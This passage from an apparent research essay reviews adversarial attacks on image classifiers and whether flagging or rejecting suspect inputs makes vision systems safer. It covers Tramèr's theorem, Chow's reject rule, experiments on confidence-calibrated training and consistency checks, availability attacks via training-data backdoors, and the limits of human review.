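A later version of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, returns to classification. It includes a simple task in which a defender can neither correctly label nor flag an attack. Each normal input contains a bit, 0 or 1, together with an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier quickly learns to output the visible bit. The attacker encrypts one bit and writes an unrelated random bit beside it. Without the key, no efficient defender can distinguish this input from a normal one or guess its label better than chance.

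The new version also proves that every learnable task with two classes has either an attack of this general kind or a defence, provided that the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources. This refines a result from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which left a third possibility open. A defence here is a fairly weak guarantee. Against any given attacker, the defender must either label most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a measurably different rate from normal inputs, which does not require catching most attacks.

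### Applying the theorem to people

People can usually still name the object in an image at noise levels they notice. Most people in Redgrave and Czajka's survey could see noise at 8/255, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that people could usually name the object even at 16/255. Tramèr's theorem is therefore not needed to explain why people can name objects at 4/255. Because people can both notice the noise and name the object, their success does not suggest that a machine could detect adversarial images without also being able to classify them robustly.

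The survey also does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its noise was designed only to fool a network. Under the theorem, a flagging system must handle every change within the budget, including patterns designed to evade flagging.

Even a person who met the conditions could not carry out the search alone. An experimenter would have to show them one neighbouring image after another until they accepted one. People evidently name a grainy panda by some quicker method. Tramèr takes human vision as a sign that an efficient and robust classifier is possible. That assumption is reasonable for small changes, but it is not exactly true at 8/255, since attacked CIFAR-10 images deceived Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers.

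Gaziv and colleagues' pictures offer a better chance of finding people who can detect an attack they cannot resist. At an L2 budget of 30, most participants no longer chose the original category, but nobody asked them whether the pictures looked altered. If people flagged nearly all of these pictures while accepting ordinary photographs, they would be detecting changes that stop them from naming the original object. This would be consistent with the theorem, because reliable detection at a budget of 30 implies correct labelling only up to 15.

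## When flagging makes a vision system safer

The value of a flag depends on how the system responds to it. If a car's classifier misreads a stop sign but flags the image, the car can slow down, look again or alert the driver instead of acting on the mistake. This is the main argument for giving classifiers something like human doubt. *When Not to Classify* (2017) adds that in medicine, robotics or finance, withholding a label can trigger a cautious action instead of a drastic one. Withholding a label also gives less information to an attacker who is querying the classifier to copy it.

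The argument assumes that flags fall mainly on errors, and that the cautious action is safer than a guess. Either assumption can fail.

### When to withhold a label

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rejection option to C. K. Chow, whose rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of rejecting. In a simplified form of the notation in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), the rule is:

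give the best label if r(x) ≤ k; reject if r(x) > k

Here r(x) is the expected loss from labelling image x, and k is the loss from rejecting it. If every error has a loss of L and the best label has a probability p of being right, r(x) is (1 − p)L. Suppose that misreading a road sign has a loss of 100 and alerting the driver has a loss of 5. The system should reject the image when (1 − p) × 100 is more than 5, that is, when p is below 95%. If alerting the driver had a loss of 20, the system should reject the image only when p is below 80%.

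Chow's rule needs the true value of p. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that a rejection rule of this kind is optimal when the distribution of the data is known, but an attacker changes that distribution. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of the ordinary images to which it gives 99% confidence. If one in 20 of the images given that confidence is a successful attack, the classifier is right about only 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of them. At the first set of costs it should reject them all, but it still gives them 99% confidence.

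### Training robustness and rejection together

One remedy is to train a network so that its confidence falls when someone alters the image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, did this by changing the answer that the network should learn for altered images. Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label with full confidence. Their method sets the target confidence in the correct class to

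λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

and divides the rest equally among the other classes. K is the number of classes and d is the largest change to any colour value. With ten classes, the target is 100% for an unaltered image, 41% after a change of a tenth of the budget, and about 10%, the same as a guess, after half of it.

Stutz and colleagues expected the low confidence to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. They trained networks only on L∞ changes of up to 0.03 (about 8/255), then let them reject images below a confidence threshold. The threshold rejected at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. These are the error rates among attacked pictures that could pass it:

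| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10, new method | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.03 (familiar) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| L∞ 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| L2 of 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| Altered border | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

The new method did much better against several unfamiliar attacks, although on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse against the familiar one.

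Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, then attacked it harder, trying every wrong class and several step sizes. They used Tramèr's definition of success, which lets a system reject altered pictures but not originals. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered the system's success rate from 43.7% to 27.7% at 8/255, and from 38.2% to 8.8% at 16/255.

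Chen and colleagues also tested a method from *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which uses the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the class the network picks has more than 50%, the true class has more than 50% when the pick is right and less than 50% when it is wrong. Knowing both probabilities would then separate right picks from wrong ones perfectly. But the true class is unknown in practice, so the network has to estimate its probability, and an attacker can try to distort the estimate.

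Chen and colleagues' own method is a consistency check. It takes ten small steps away from the image, searching for another image within about 1.4/255 that the network labels differently, and rejects the original if it finds one. This approximates, with less computation, the search that Tramèr uses to turn a classifier into a detector.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Clean pictures rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
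|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, low confidence rejected | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 9.1% | 93.2% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Coupled confidence scores | 12.1% | 89.4% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training with consistency check | 9.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

Rejecting low-confidence pictures added only 2.4 points to the success rate at 8/255, while the consistency check added 9.1. The check also reduced the share of clean pictures that the network mislabelled from 15.2% to about 9.9%, and over half of the clean pictures the check rejected were ones the network would have got wrong.

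These were small networks. The best current networks do far better at 8/255 without rejecting any pictures, so improving the classifier has so far helped more than letting it reject pictures.

More accurate classifiers, however, are not always better at flagging the pictures they would mislabel. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing training methods under the same conditions. Its main measure reflects how often a network accepts a picture and mislabels it, averaged over possible thresholds for acceptance. One method was 1.9 points more accurate than standard adversarial training, averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, but scored slightly worse on this measure. With the risk of error held to 5%, networks trained with three strong methods could label only 18 to 26% of attacked pictures.

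Sournac and colleagues' method trains a network to keep its evidence for each class stable under attack. Its average accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method, and it also reduced accepted errors. But their main test used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to change the predicted label. An attacker who also targeted the network's uncertainty estimate might do more damage.

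### Counting the cost of rejection

Tests of rejection often don't penalise a system for rejecting an altered image. Chen and colleagues object that a car which rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign may need a human to take over, even though it could have read the sign correctly. They therefore also ran tests in which rejecting a slightly altered image counts as a failure.

Confidence-calibrated training did very badly in these tests. For every CIFAR-10 picture tested, the attacker could either cause a wrong label within the full budget or cause a rejection with a change of at most 0.4/255, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to record. The training target helps explain this, since the model is trained to be much less confident after only a tenth of the budget.

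The consistency check performed well when rejections counted as failures only for small changes. But if every rejection counts as a failure, its success rate at 8/255 drops from 56.7% to at most 44.4%, below the 47.6% for the same network without the option to reject.

These figures give a rough break-even point. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm and a rejection does k units. With the check, the attacker can cause errors on 43.3% of pictures and rejections on about another 12.3%, so the total harm per 100 pictures is 43.3 + 12.3k. Without the check, it is 52.4. The check is therefore worthwhile if k is below about 0.74, which means rejecting a picture must be at least a quarter less harmful than mislabelling it.

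### How many flags are real

As with edited photographs, most flags are false when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 80% of attacks and 5% of ordinary images. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 80 of the 100 attacks along with 4,995 ordinary images, so only about 1.6% of the images it flags are attacks.

The next table shows how this share changes as attacks become more common. It also includes Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, using its hit rates against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10.

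| Detector | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% hits, 5% false alarms | 1.6% | 14% | 64% | 94% |
| Verifier: 39% hits, 5% false alarms | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 89% |
| Verifier: 21.5% hits, 1% false alarms | 2.1% | 18% | 70% | 96% |

A stricter threshold makes the verifier's flags more trustworthy, but it then misses nearly four attacks in five.

Checking flags can be worthwhile even when few are real. If 1.6% of flags are real attacks, a system finds one attack for about every 63 flags checked, so checking saves money if catching an attack saves more than 63 times what a check costs. A bank examining photographed cheques might easily save that much, but a site that hosts holiday photographs might not.

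Attackers also influence how common attacks are. A website may receive no adversarial images for months and then thousands in a day, and a camera approaching a stickered sign may record the same attack in every frame. A flagging threshold that suits quiet periods can be far too strict during an attack.

### Attackers who want to be flagged

Some attackers would be satisfied with a rejection. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) distinguishes integrity violations, which let an attacker reach something the classifier protects, from availability violations, which keep legitimate users out. Letting a classifier reject inputs can protect against integrity violations but give attackers a new way to cause availability violations.

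*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can force abstentions in systems that label an image only if they can prove that no small change would alter the label. The attacker adds some doctored examples to the training data. The network then behaves normally until an image contains a chosen trigger, when the system usually fails to produce a proof and abstains. Any proofs it does produce are still valid. Doctoring 1% of the training data cut the share of images with a proof by up to 95 percentage points.

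The operator can misuse rejection too. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a model's owner deliberately lowering the model's confidence for certain inputs to deny service. A company could use this to turn away unwanted customers while appearing merely cautious.

An attacker could also trigger flags as a distraction. If a team can check 5,000 images a day and already has that many to check, someone who submits 5,000 harmless images designed to trigger the detector will force the team to fall behind or skip half the queue. A real attack is then more likely to get through.

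The harm this does depends on what the system does after a rejection. Lorenz and colleagues contrast a spam filter with a car's obstacle detector, which has to respond in real time. A mail server can hold a suspicious message for an hour, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash, so an attacker might do harm just by getting an image flagged. For a car, the penalty for rejection in Chow's rule changes with speed, traffic and whether an alert driver is available, so a fixed threshold will be wrong in many situations. Slowing gently while taking more pictures carries a lower penalty than stopping, and would justify flagging more images.

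### Showing flagged images to a person

People and automated detectors have partly different weaknesses. Viewers notice most patches and strong recolouring but often miss faint noise, which many detectors are trained on. A human reviewer therefore helps most where the detector is weak, but may be unable to confirm the detector's correct flags.

Suppose faint noise added to a photo of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon". A detector correctly flags the image, and a reviewer has to decide whether someone has tampered with it. The reviewer sees an ordinary panda, dismisses the flag as a false alarm, and releases the image with the wrong label. It would be better to hide the label and ask the reviewer what the picture shows. The reviewer can answer "panda" without seeing the noise, which corrects the label, and the disagreement with the classifier is evidence of a problem. This will not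 work when the attack also changes what people see, as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with robust networks.

Human review cannot help with images that the detector never flags. A team could also have people check a small random sample of unflagged images for patches the detector missed. A person adds little to a machine that makes the same mistakes, even if both are highly accurate. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a measure called error consistency for assessing whether two observers get the same images wrong.

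None of the studies that asked people to pick out altered images showed them a machine's flag first, so their detection rates may not apply to reviewers who see flags. These reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly. Folke and colleagues' participants mostly assumed that a classifier was right when they had no further help. Reviewers who do the same might treat the absence of a flag as proof that an image is safe.

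The opposite risk is that reviewers stop taking flags seriously because so few are real. In Wolfe and colleagues' search task, people missed 30% of rare targets. If reviewers missed the same share of the 80 attacks flagged in the example above, the whole system would stop only 56 attacks out of 100. Adding known attacks to the queue, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, might keep them alert.

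### Whether doubt is what protects people

Copying human doubt in a vision system makes most sense if doubt is what protects people from adversarial images. Doubt almost certainly isn't what protects them from the smallest changes, because people seldom notice those. It may matter more when people cannot easily name what an image shows, but few experiments have measured doubt in such cases.

A better-supported explanation is that human vision relies on more robust features, such as overall shape. Gaziv and colleagues' results with robust networks fit this explanation. If it is right, engineers should focus on building better classifiers and use rejection as a backup.

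Guo and colleagues recorded from neurons in a monkey's visual cortex and found that units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons to computed image changes of the same size. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. This suggests that biological features are more robust than those of ordinary networks, but not necessarily more robust than those of adversarially trained ones.

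The recordings also support another explanation, that attackers cannot inspect a brain as they can a network. Guo and colleagues had to compute their attacks from an approximate model of the neurons, which they improved with each day's recordings. Between the second and sixth days, the smallest attacks became 2.7 times as effective. A better model might have produced still stronger attacks, so the neurons' measured sensitivity is a minimum. However, the experiment covered only 21 recording sites, and changing one site's response is much easier than making an animal mistake one object for another.

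People may also resist some attacks because they cannot see the changes to the image. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science between what a system can do and what it does under particular conditions. If a network responds to a tiny change and people do not, the reason may be that human eyes are not sharp enough to detect it, rather than that people understand objects better. But limited acuity cannot explain why people still name objects correctly when they can see the noise.

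Firestone's distinction also applies to uncertainty. A standard classifier has to choose a label, so the lack of an "unsure" output does not prove that it has no useful information about its own errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that it often has such information for ordinary images, and a rejection option lets engineers use it. An adaptive attack removes most of that information or makes it misleading, so a rejection option alone is not enough.

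Finally, people can usually look at an object again from another angle. A new angle changes the pixels, and Zhou and Firestone note that a small rotation usually undoes attacks like the one on the panda. Longer viewing did little to protect Gaziv and colleagues' participants, but they were looking at fixed pictures. A car that flags a sign could get a similar benefit from comparing several frames as it approaches, although a sticker designed to work from any angle may mislead it in all of them.
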